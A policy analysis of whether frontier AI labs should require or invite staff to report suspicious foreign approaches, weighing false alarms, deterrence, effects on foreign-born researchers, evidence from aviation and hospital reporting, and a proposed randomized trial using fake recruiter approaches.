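Suppose two of the 400 people in covered roles at the invented lab are hiding paid work for a foreign company, so b is 0.5 percent. A yearly check flags 80 percent of such people and 5 percent of everyone else. On average, it will flag 1.6 of the two and about 20 of the other 398, so only about 7 percent of the flagged employees are hiding such work. If nobody at the lab is hiding such work, the check will still flag about 20 people on average, all of them wrongly.

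The same check is far more useful on someone the lab already has reason to suspect. If other evidence makes it 50 percent likely that an engineer is hiding paid work, a flag raises the chance to 94 percent. The National Research Council found a similar contrast for lie-detector tests. In its example, failing the test raised the chance that a person was lying from 50 percent to 81 percent, but from 0.1 percent to only 0.4 percent. This contrast is the strongest support for using an omission to corroborate other evidence, and a good argument against treating it as proof.

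A lab can reduce false alarms by acting only when two checks agree. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, the two together would flag about one innocent person at the invented lab instead of 20, and 56 percent of flags would be correct. But the chance of catching each guilty person would fall from 80 to 64 percent. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which demanding more matches removes false alarms quickly at first but eventually lets the guilty escape as well. In practice, though, the two checks' mistakes are rarely unrelated. An engineer from Guangzhou who visits her parents every year and shares a common name with a company director there could fail both the travel check and the registry check.

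A lab that buys an AI tool for this work should ask for its false-alarm rate. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested language models on the records of an invented company. Two models had the same overall accuracy score, but one wrongly flagged 2.1 percent of ordinary activity and the other 81.3 percent. The first referred three people for investigation and the second 41.

The draft security standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for a team from several disciplines to handle insider threats, and its guidance describes combining technical and other information. Such a team could compare a contact report with access logs before anyone questions an employee. Some of the best information may come from outside the company, as did the tip about Ding's appearance at an investor conference. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the government share classified threat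 intelligence with labs. A warning that a foreign service has a source on a particular team would raise the base rate for that team and make every other check more reliable.

### Whether the duty deters anyone

Deterrence has the least evidence behind it. The National Research Council thought lie-detector tests probably deterred some people, but was "struck by the lack of scientific evidence" on what makes deterrence work. A reporting form is less frightening than a lie detector. The Council also calculated that even three lie-detector tests would probably not have exposed Robert Hanssen of the FBI during his 15 years of spying.

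The threat of dismissal would deter the bribed employee in the earlier example only if he thought the chance of being caught was above 30 percent. Google's system found between 20 and 27 percent of the simulated attackers. Other checks would raise the chance of detection, and a nervous employee might overestimate it. But Herbig found that 68 percent of offenders since 1990 received no payment, and that divided loyalties were the second most common motive after money. The threat of losing stock may do little to deter someone who spies out of loyalty to another country.

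The duty may do more to deter recruiters than to catch employees who don't report. If each loyal employee has a 60 percent chance of reporting an approach, a recruiter who approaches two of them has an 84 percent chance of exposure. He might give up on the lab, or approach one person at a time and work through friends. The lab would probably lose fewer people to him, but it would hear about fewer approaches. Its security team couldn't tell from the drop in reports whether he had given up or become more careful.

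## Effects on recruiting and scientific exchange

A rule that makes foreign recruiters more cautious may also put off honest researchers, who could turn down a job at the lab or stop talking to colleagues abroad. US labs have a lot to lose from this, because many of the people they want to hire grew up in other countries, especially China.

### How far US labs depend on foreign-born researchers

The labs don't publish their employees' origins, so most estimates rely on data about researchers who publish papers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) listed the 100 AI researchers in the United States with the most papers, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a measure that combines the two. Of the 217 different people on these lists, 70 percent were born or educated abroad, including 50 people from China.

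Khawam and Schnabel date this figure to July 2023, but CSET recorded the researchers' positions in September 2022, and the researchers' papers appeared between 2010 and 2021. About 74 percent held university posts while publishing, and most were late in their careers or retired. The figure is probably a better description of the professors who taught today's lab staff than of the staff themselves.

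Khawam and Schnabel base the 38 percent mentioned earlier, the share of leading conference authors with Chinese undergraduate degrees, on NeurIPS 2024 (one of the field's main conferences) and similar events. They add that 72 percent of China-educated researchers work at US institutions, and credit MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute. The numbers match "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which is on a website with MacroPolo's name but is probably not MacroPolo's work. MacroPolo announced that it had closed and would publish nothing new on its archived site. A later home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, gives 47 percent where the tracker gives 38. By its own description, the tracker also covers everyone who wrote more than 9,000 papers, apart from some in industry, yet it counts only 4,622 people.

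MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), the last edition that is clearly genuine, covers NeurIPS 2022. Researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees made up 47 percent of the conference's top-tier authors, up from 29 percent in 2019. Among top-tier authors working in the United States, 38 percent had Chinese undergraduate degrees and 37 percent had American ones, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. A genuine 38 percent figure therefore exists, but it describes a different group and an earlier conference.

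City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites newer numbers from The Economist. Half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 had started out in China. Nearly 70 percent of those with Chinese undergraduate degrees had stayed there, so it is hard to believe that 72 percent work in the United States. Counting people by undergraduate degree can also miss some who grew up in China. Brookings gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora and would be counted as American because he went to college at Berkeley.

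There is less evidence about the labs themselves, but it is similar. All 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab were immigrants, and seven were born in China (Metz and Tan, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, 2025). Immigrants founded or co-founded 25 of the 42 American companies on a 2025 Forbes list of AI start-ups (Institute for Progress, *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI*, 2025). Roughly 70 percent of Silicon Valley's college-educated tech workers were born abroad, according to Lawfare. If the same share applied to the 400 people in the invented lab's covered roles, about 280 of them would be foreign-born.

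### The China Initiative and the NIH inquiries

We found no study of how a contact-reporting duty affects recruiting at an AI lab. The nearest evidence comes from universities, where the government investigated scientists' foreign ties. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to fight economic espionage and ended it in 2022. In some cases, prosecutors accused professors of hiding Chinese appointments or funding but did not allege theft. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) notes that many of the high-profile cases collapsed.

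The best-known survey, *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023), covered 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. According to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 61 percent were considering leaving the country and 45 percent were avoiding federal grants. The 2022 preprint reports that 84 percent of those who wanted to avoid grants feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. Requiring lab employees to report contacts could cause the same fear.

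The survey used a convenience sample of people the researchers could easily reach. Frightened scientists had more reason to respond, and the researchers warn of bias. They also tracked the affiliations in more than 200 million papers. According to SCCEI, departures of China-born scientists rose 75 percent after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. But departures had been growing before the China Initiative, and the later rise coincided with a pandemic and better research jobs in China.

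The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, began its own inquiries in 2018 into grant holders with unreported foreign ties. These inquiries are a closer comparison because NIH can't prosecute anyone, so it mainly threatened people's grants and jobs. Jeffrey Mervis wrote in a 2023 *Science* article, cited in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026), that the inquiries had "upended hundreds of lives and destroyed scores of academic careers".

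The harm spread beyond those careers. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used publication records from 2010 to 2021 and interviews with scientists, and found that the inquiries had reduced US scientists' productivity. According to *Pandora's Box*, NIH's director later acknowledged that Asian and Asian American researchers "may feel targeted and alienated".

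There is less sign of damage in computer science. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counts 1,078 US computer science professors of Chinese descent, about half of whom had at most seven years of faculty experience. The paper treats this as evidence that tensions have hurt older professors. But it also reports that the group has grown by about 10 percent a year. At that rate the group would nearly double in seven years (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), so about half its members would have joined in that time even if nobody had left.

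The most relevant data on departures come from Sheehan and Zhuang, who followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who had papers at NeurIPS 2019 and worked at US institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. That is close to the historical rate for Chinese students who came for doctorates, about 90 percent of whom stayed long term. Many more scientists evidently consider leaving than actually leave, although the survey covered a broader group.

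Those who do leave can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models now compete with American ones. Sheehan and Zhuang also see signs that more of China's talented researchers never come to the United States. This loss would be the hardest for labs to notice because these researchers never apply.

### Why the effect at a lab could be smaller or larger

The university evidence probably overstates the harm a narrow rule would do, because a company form is much less frightening than a federal investigation. A professor under the China Initiative could go to prison for leaving something off a disclosure, while a lab employee who reports late under a well-designed amnesty would get a reminder. Lab staff have also already accepted nondisclosure agreements and monitored computers.

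Employees' fear of making mistakes depends heavily on what triggers a report. Suppose an employee at the invented lab overlooks one in a hundred reportable contacts. Her chance of breaking the rule at least once in a year is 33 percent under the nationality trigger, which covers 40 of her contacts, and 2 percent under the conduct trigger, which covers two.

On the other hand, lab researchers can change jobs much more easily than professors, who may have a laboratory, students and tenure to give up. Yao Shunyu, a physicist, resigned from Anthropic on September 19, 2025, and joined Google DeepMind ten days later. In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (Yao 2025), he attributed about 40 percent of the decision to Anthropic's statements about China, which the company had called an "adversarial nation". He said he couldn't discuss most of his other reasons because they involved internal information.

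Yao is only one person, and he objected to public statements, not to a reporting rule. But a lab that introduces a reporting duty with a memo about the Chinese threat could provoke the same reaction, even if the rule doesn't mention nationality.

Senior people also change labs quickly. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper behind most current language models, announced he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days later, the Nobel laureate John Jumper said he was leaving for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Five current and former DeepMind employees told Fortune (2026) that people had recently left because of rivals' cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and stock in companies about to go public. Filling in two short forms a year is unlikely to matter as much as these reasons,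 though it could add to the grievances of someone already unhappy.

Some employees can't leave quickly. Fortune (2025) reports that Google DeepMind uses noncompete clauses that keep some AI researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months. California generally doesn't enforce such clauses, so they do little to help a San Francisco lab keep its researchers. An engineer on a work visa needs a new sponsor before moving, so she may stay at a lab whose rules she resents.

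A lab that requires reporting on its own risks losing candidates to competitors that don't. If every lab required it, researchers couldn't avoid it by switching labs, but they could return to a university or go abroad. The labs would need antitrust advice before agreeing with each other on terms of employment.

China is the main alternative, and its companies recruit openly. ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS 2025, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering ByteDance said, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too." The article also mentions a Yao Shunyu who left OpenAI for Tencent. He is a different person from the former Anthropic researcher of the same name, so checking employees' names against company records can misidentify people.

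### Conferences, papers and open-source work

Labs allow less scientific exchange than they used to, so a reporting duty would have less of it to reduce. Yao wrote that people doing core research no longer write papers. A rule about co-authors would change little at a lab where that is true.

Some larger companies still publish a lot. Google ranked second among the affiliations of NeurIPS 2025 authors, behind Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Nikkei Asia. Metz and Tan cite figures from alphaXiv, a company that tracks AI research, showing that Microsoft has shared credit with Chinese organizations on at least 92 prominent papers since 2018, and Meta on at least 28.

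A duty to report foreign co-authors would therefore matter more at these companies, and it would burden some staff more than others. In the CSET study, the international collaboration rate was 50 percent for researchers born or educated abroad and 38 percent for the rest. Those born or educated abroad were also more likely to work often with people from their probable home country.

Even a conduct trigger could do harm at conferences if the lab words it badly. About 25,000 people attended NeurIPS 2025, and visitors to a poster often ask how the presenter trained a model. The sample rule doesn't require employees to report a conversation just because it happens at a conference, but it does require them to report anyone who asks for unpublished technical information. A curious graduate student could easily do that, and some researchers would skip the poster session to avoid the paperwork. The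 lab could exempt questions asked openly at a talk or poster, unless the person asking keeps pressing after a refusal or offers something in return for an answer.

A badly drafted rule can quickly cause offense, as happened at NeurIPS in March 2026. The conference published restrictions that appeared to bar submissions from organizations in a US sanctions database, including dozens of Chinese organizations. The China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for funding to attend, Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS then apologized, blamed a miscommunication with its legal team and said the restrictions covered only a narrower list. The reversal came after four days, but the damage continued, according to The Wire China (2026), and some Chinese scientists refused to help oversee paper review.

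Barring people's work is much harsher than asking an employee to report a conversation. But if a lab publishes an overly broad contact rule and corrects it a week later, its staff and their colleagues abroad may also remember the original rule.

In open-source work, information also flows into the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American start-ups build on Chinese models such as Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. A lab engineer who maintains shared tools with Chinese developers may learn a lot about how those models work. She might stop collaborating with them if their nationality triggered a reporting requirement.

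### Whether clear rules protect foreign-born staff

Some foreign-born employees might be better off with a contact-reporting duty, because they may otherwise be excluded. The June 2026 order shut Anthropic's foreign staff out of two of its models, and calls to hire only citizens have continued. A lab with a working system of safeguards can argue that it doesn't need to keep out whole nationalities.

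Khawam and Schnabel argue that Chinese employees have the most to gain from vetting that depends on an employee's access. Existing license exceptions let labs share certain controlled technology with nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers nationals of China. A lab must apply for a license for each Chinese employee who needs such technology, and keep that person away from the work while it waits. A lab may be in a better position when it applies if it already has the safeguards the government might require as a condition of a license.

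A report can also protect the person who files it. Mint (2026) reports that the Saudi royal who wanted to recruit Alfozan told him Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. An innocent engineer who had reported such a message would have a dated record of her disclosure if colleagues later questioned the friendship. After NIH's acknowledgment, the head of the Asian American Scholar Forum said policies that are "written down and specified" help reduce racial bias, according to *Pandora's Box*.

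The NIH inquiries are also the best evidence against this argument, because they concerned ties that scientists had a written duty to disclose, and that duty gave the investigators their grounds. Such a duty protects employees only if they can tell what it requires and their employer forgives honest mistakes. A file of foreign contacts could even help an anxious company or government decide whom to exclude, which is another reason to collect reports about conduct instead.

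There is also no sign that a contact rule would have prevented the June order. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that employees' contacts came up in the negotiations that followed. The argument is plausible, but no lab is known to have kept its foreign staff because it had a reporting rule.

Matt Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of US AI research, and that it is hard to imagine espionage doing enough damage to outweigh this. If he is right, excluding them would do more harm than good. But his comparison doesn't settle whether labs should adopt a reporting duty, because most of these researchers would presumably stay if the duty were mild. A lab would have to weigh the loss of the few who left against the thefts the duty would prevent, and nobody has measured either.

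### Measures that would show harm

A lab can watch for harm by comparing foreign-born staff and candidates with others, using the same safeguards for information about origin as in the audit for uneven enforcement.

| Measure | Sign of harm | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Offer acceptance | It falls among candidates from abroad but holds steady among others | Visa changes, or a better offer from a rival |
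| Departures by group | More foreign-born staff leave covered roles or ask to move out of them | Stock that has just vested, or a colleague's new start-up |
| Conference attendance | Covered staff travel or present less than colleagues outside covered roles | Limits on publishing, or fear of being refused re-entry to the United States |
| Reasons people give | Candidates and leavers mention the rule to an outside interviewer | Some may name the rule to avoid discussing a manager or pay |

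Many Chinese researchers are wary of leaving the United States in case officials don't let them back in, according to Metz and Tan. That fear alone could reduce their attendance at conferences abroad, so a fall would be weak evidence against a reporting rule unless their attendance at American conferences fell too.

Small numbers make any effect on recruiting hard to detect. Suppose the invented lab makes 40 offers a year to China-educated candidates for covered roles, and acceptances drop from 28 to 24 after the rule takes effect. Even if the rule had no effect, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in five. If five such labs pooled their figures and acceptances fell from 140 to 120 out of 200, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large less than one time in 50.

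A single lab will learn more by asking people. An outside firm could call everyone who turned down an offer and ask why before mentioning the rule, so that the question doesn't suggest the answer. The lab could also introduce the rule in half of its covered teams first and compare transfer requests between the two halves. It should start counting a year before the rule takes effect to have a baseline for the first year.

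## Choosing between mandatory and voluntary reporting

A lab can require its staff to report suspicious approaches or invite them to. Counterintelligence agencies can't make ordinary companies adopt either policy, so their published advice shows what they think a company will accept. Most of it recommends giving staff an easy way to report but doesn't recommend requiring them to.

### What the agencies ask of companies

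The FBI's *The Insider Threat*, a brochure for managers that includes cases up to January 2011, recommends that companies give employees "non-threatening, convenient ways" to report suspicions, which in context are mostly about coworkers. The brochure also lists unreported foreign contacts as a possible sign of spying. That sign means little at a company that doesn't require employees to report such contacts, but the brochure doesn't advise companies to adopt that requirement.

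The FBI also wants companies to call early. Roman Rozhavsky, then an acting section chief in its Counterintelligence Division, said it wanted contact "even on suspicions", according to Dark Reading's *FBI Encounters Reporting an Insider Security Incident to the Feds*. The FBI is asking companies to report to the government, and they are free to ignore the request.

The Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) publish joint guidance for technology start-ups called Secure Innovation. The British version, *Secure Innovation* (2023), from the protective security agency NPSA and the cybersecurity agency NCSC, advises companies to make reporting "easy and routine", avoid blame, and tell the people involved what came of their reports. The American version, ODNI's *Secure Innovation*, gives the same advice and suggests extra training and support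 for high-risk roles. Both recommend a reporting channel and awareness training, but neither recommends requiring employees to report contacts.

The British booklet describes how criminals tried to pay a Tesla employee in 2020 to install malicious software at one of the company's factories. The employee reported the offer, and the FBI arrested a Russian national. The case is good evidence that an honest report can stop an attack, but it doesn't show whether mandatory or voluntary reporting is more likely to produce one. In another case, an employee of an American agricultural company allegedly discussed jobs with Chinese officials for two years before copying the company's files. For that case, NPSA and NCSC recommend monitoring travel, computer use and memory cards.

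The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of ODNI, addressed foreign contacts in a September 2025 bulletin on Chinese-backed pitch competitions. Government of Canada's *Safeguarding Western Tech Startups* advises companies to record any increase in foreign contact after such an event and to call the FBI or Canada's intelligence service if they think someone has targeted them. Both steps are voluntary. The center's July 2024 bulletin, *Safeguarding Our Innovation*, has little bearing on employees' contacts because it concerns foreign investment in start-ups, according to ODNI's *NCSC and Partners Warn U.S. Emerging Technology Startups* (2024).

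The center's April 2026 bulletin warns about people who collect technology for a foreign government without any direct relationship with its intelligence service. Some don't know they are doing it, and some are US citizens (ODNI, 2026). A lab would miss all of these people if it asked employees only about contact with foreign intelligence officers, and it would miss the US citizens among them if it asked only about contact with foreigners.

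Public advice for AI companies has been more limited. AFOSI, the Air Force's investigations office, named AI among the technologies most at risk from pitch competitions. After Alfozan's arrest, FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting AI secrets "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities", Mint reported. Jay Clayton, who is also Director of National Intelligence, told CNBC that companies need to be wary of espionage, Timothy Frudd wrote in The Epoch Times. These warnings came with no duty to report and no reporting channel. ODNI's *Resources*, a list of the center's publications, includes titles for start-ups, universities and the space industry, but none for AI labs. Officials may be more specific in private briefings.

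Gekker and colleagues treat dedicated channels between labs and government as yet to be built. The experts they consulted ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second among all AI security priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Without such a channel, a lab that receives a good report can warn its own staff but may have no quick way to warn other labs.

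The agencies' preference for voluntary reporting channels is only weak evidence that voluntary reporting works better. Secure Innovation is written for start-ups, which may have only ten employees and where a disciplinary code would be out of place. A frontier lab has thousands of employees and faces much more capable adversaries, so it could reasonably require reporting.

### Whether compulsion produces more reports

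The closest evidence comes from defense contractors, aviation and hospitals.

Contractors' cleared staff are required to report suspicious contacts and strongly encouraged to do so. *Insider Threats*, a leaflet from the Defense Security Service (later DCSA), told them it was "better to have reported overzealously than never to have reported at all." The result is many thousands of suspicious contact reports a year from over a million people. If the total were 20,000, that would be one report for every 50 people, a hundredth of the rate assumed for covered staff at the invented lab. Employees probably file more than that, because companies filter reports before passing them to the government. But the separate duty to report on coworkers, as described earlier, produces very few reports.

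Aviation has the best-known voluntary system. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration started a voluntary reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension. The program now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

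A 2001 Danish law made incident reporting compulsory for aviation staff but offered similar protection, keeping reports confidential and shielding people who reported promptly from punishment. Air traffic controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Because the duty and the protection were introduced together, their separate effects are unknown. The American program gets a great many reports without any duty to report, which suggests that the protection caused much of Denmark's increase.

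A duty to report can achieve little on its own, as the experience of hospitals shows. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had reported only about 14 percent of the cases in which Medicare patients came to harm. In about 60 percent of the cases, staff had not thought of the event as something to report. In states that legally require hospitals to report serious harm to a state agency, the inspector general estimated that hospitals had reported only about one in 12 of the events the rules covered.

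The hospital finding probably applies best to AI labs. An engineer who mistakes a paid "expert interview" for ordinary consulting won't report it under any rule, so training on what to report may matter more than the penalty for not reporting.

The aviation evidence needs more caution. Pilots use the program partly to protect themselves from penalties, but an engineer who has turned down a stranger's offer has done nothing wrong and gains nothing from immunity. A near miss may also show up on radar or in another crew's report, while a conversation in a cafe usually leaves no record. Still, reporting ought to be easier for the engineer, who only has to describe someone else's behavior, whereas a pilot has to admit a mistake. NASA's role suggests that a lab might hear more if the independent adviser proposed for whistleblowers could also take reports from employees who don't want to go to the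 security team.

### Embarrassment and candor

The best argument for mandatory reporting is that it makes reporting ordinary. An engineer who gets an odd dinner invitation may worry that the security team will think her paranoid or self-important, or that she is betraying a friend. If everyone in her role has to report such invitations, she doesn't have to decide whether the friend is a spy. If he asks her a sensitive question, she can also end the conversation politely by saying she would have to report it. That may put off someone who was only testing whether she could be recruited.

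Mandatory reporting can also be fairer to outsiders. If reporting is optional, employees decide who looks suspicious, and some will report a Chinese consultant who offers them $500 but not an American who offers the same. A rule that covers any such offer gives them less room to choose by nationality, though they can still ignore it.

Voluntary reporting works best for employees who fear they have already done something wrong. Suppose an engineer accepted $500 to talk to a contact for an hour, and three weeks later thinks she said too much. If reporting is mandatory, she may have broken one rule by talking and another by waiting, and she has to trust the lab's amnesty to protect her. A voluntary channel has no deadline, but she could still get into trouble for what she said, so it needs a promise of leniency for honest mistakes as much as a mandatory rule does.

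Requiring employees to report, with a binding amnesty, would keep most of the candor of voluntary reporting and still make reporting the norm, much as in Denmark. However, employees have to believe the promise of amnesty, and the recent dismissals at OpenAI may have made that harder there. A lab in that position may do better to start with a voluntary channel and let employees see how the lab treats the first few people who use it.

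### Five designs compared

A lab has five main options, and each includes the training in the one before it:

- **Training only.** Staff learn what an approach looks like, but nobody tells them where to report one.
- **Voluntary channel.** Staff can also tell a named person, without penalty if they don't.
- **Approach duty.** People in covered roles must report suspicious approaches, under the narrower rule drafted earlier with its exemptions and amnesty. Everyone else can use the channel.
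- **Approach duty plus foreign ties.** People in covered roles must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals.
- **Clearance-style reporting.** All staff report both.

Public accounts suggest that labs now rely roughly on training alone. The Frontier Model Forum recommends training partly to improve "peer-to-peer accountability". Training may help an engineer refuse a recruiter's offer, but the recruiter can then try her colleague, who won't have heard about him. A voluntary reporting channel is an inexpensive way to fix this. Making reporting mandatory should add reports from employees who recognize an approach but otherwise wouldn't bother or dare to mention it, although no one has measured how many such employees there are.

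Requiring reports of foreign ties might reveal a patient recruiter earlier, but it would also produce many reports about relatives and friends. A lab could get some of the benefit with fewer of these reports by using the optional clause on private contact with foreign officials. Extending the requirement to all staff could make the useful reports harder to find.

By the earlier estimates, the 400 people in covered roles at the hypothetical lab would spend about 270 hours a year reporting every approach made to them, whether reporting was mandatory or voluntary. If each of them also filed ten reports about foreign ties, the total would rise to about 1,600 hours. If all 4,000 employees reported both approaches and foreign ties, they would file 48,000 reports and spend 16,000 hours, the working time of about nine people. Giving the covered staff an hour of training each would take 400 hours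 under every design, which is more time than they would spend on reports under the voluntary one.

The more a lab requires of its employees, the greater its legal risk. Training carries little risk unless the trainers teach people to distrust Chinese colleagues. A voluntary channel avoids most disputes about discipline, though privacy law still applies to its records. The legal risk of a duty to report suspicious approaches depends on the labor and whistleblower exemptions drafted earlier. A duty to report foreign ties is harder to defend under discrimination law and European privacy law, especially if it covers every employee.

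The effects on trust and talent follow a similar pattern, because questions about relatives are more personal than questions about strangers and fall hardest on foreign-born staff. If 70 percent of the hypothetical lab's employees were born abroad, clearance-style reporting would mean asking roughly 2,800 people to describe their families and friends.

| Design | Approaches surfaced | Legal exposure | Hours a year at the invented lab, besides training | Trust | Talent |
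|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | Few | Very low | Almost none | Little effect | Little effect |
| Voluntary channel | More, but depends on goodwill | Low | Up to 270 | Probably best | Little effect |
| Approach duty | Perhaps the most per hour spent | Low to moderate, with exemptions | Up to 270 | Good only if staff believe the amnesty | Probably small |
| Approach duty plus foreign ties | Perhaps a few more, and earlier | High, especially in Europe | About 1,600 | Worse, mainly among foreign-born staff | Possibly serious |
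| Clearance-style reporting | Possibly fewer noticed in time | Highest | About 16,000 | Worst | Probably serious |

The last two designs cost much more and may bring no added benefit, while training alone misses reports that a simple channel would collect. For most labs, the choice is therefore between a voluntary channel and a duty to report approaches. Reading the reports takes about the same time under either, so the choice depends largely on whether the duty produces enough extra reports to justify its legal and personal burdens.

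### A trial to run before deciding

Real approaches are probably too rare to show quickly whether mandatory or voluntary reporting works better. At the contractors' rough rate of one report a year for every 50 people, the 400 covered staff would file about eight a year. A lab could instead hire an outside firm to make harmless fake approaches and count how many employees report them.

Suppose the hypothetical lab runs a trial comparing mandatory and voluntary reporting. It leaves out its 50 covered employees in the EU, where the trial would need separate legal review, and 30 others who are new or would help run it. The remaining 320 work in 40 teams of eight. The lab pairs teams with similar access and a similar share of foreign-born staff, then tosses a coin to decide which team in each pair must report contacts and which may do so voluntarily. It assigns whole teams so that people who sit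 near each other follow the same rule. Both groups need identical training, forms and amnesty, or the lab won't know what caused any difference between them.

Over six months, each employee receives one fake approach by work email or at an industry event. A typical message might offer $500 for an hour's call about how the team trains its models. The firm should vary the names and stories so that one employee's report doesn't help others recognize the fake approaches they receive. To check whether staff judge people by origin, the firm could give half of the fake recruiters American-sounding names and half Chinese-sounding names, while keeping the offers the same.

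The lab should tell everyone beforehand that it will run tests with actors, but not when. The actors must not pose as journalists, officials, union organizers or romantic partners, or threaten anyone's family. They should end the conversation before the employee reveals anything confidential. Managers should never learn who reported, and nobody should face discipline for missing a test. Employees must still report real approaches, and since they can't tell which are real, they have a reason to take every one seriously.

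The main measure is the share of fake approaches that employees report within three working days. The lab should write down how it will read the result before the first message goes out, because a security chief who wants a duty will find support for it in almost any figures. It could apply these rules in order:

1. If fewer than 30 percent of employees report in both groups, adopt neither design yet. Improve the training and repeat the trial.
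2. If an anonymous survey finds that the share of people willing to report their own mistake is at least ten percentage points lower in the duty group, keep reporting voluntary.
3. If the reporting rate is at least 15 points higher in the duty group, adopt the duty.
4. Otherwise, keep reporting voluntary, since the duty has not earned its extra cost.

For example, if 64 of the 160 people in the voluntary group report (40 percent) and 93 of the 160 in the duty group do (58 percent), the gap is 18 points, and the lab adopts the duty unless the survey results rule it out. The margin of error, after allowing for teammates who behave alike, is about 12 or 13 points either way. Leaving the survey aside, a duty that raised reporting from 40 to 60 percent would pass the test nearly four times in five, and one that made no difference would pass about one time in 100. A true gain of ten points would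 usually fail the test. A lab that considers a gain of that size worthwhile needs a larger trial, perhaps one pooled with other labs.

The lab may well be able to choose using the first rule alone. In simulated phishing tests summarized in Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches, only 20 percent of users reported the fake email, and the share fell to 11 percent among those who had clicked on it. The lab should therefore also count how many of the people who reply to the recruiter then report him, because those who reply most resemble the engineer who took the $500. Only a few dozen people may reply, which would be too few for a firm conclusion.

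A single email also can't simulate a recruiter who befriends an employee over a year at a playground. The trial measures how staff respond to fairly clumsy strangers, and a skilled recruiter might go unreported under either design. Longer deceptions would be more realistic, but employees who discovered that a new friend was an actor hired by their company would have good reason to stop trusting its security team.
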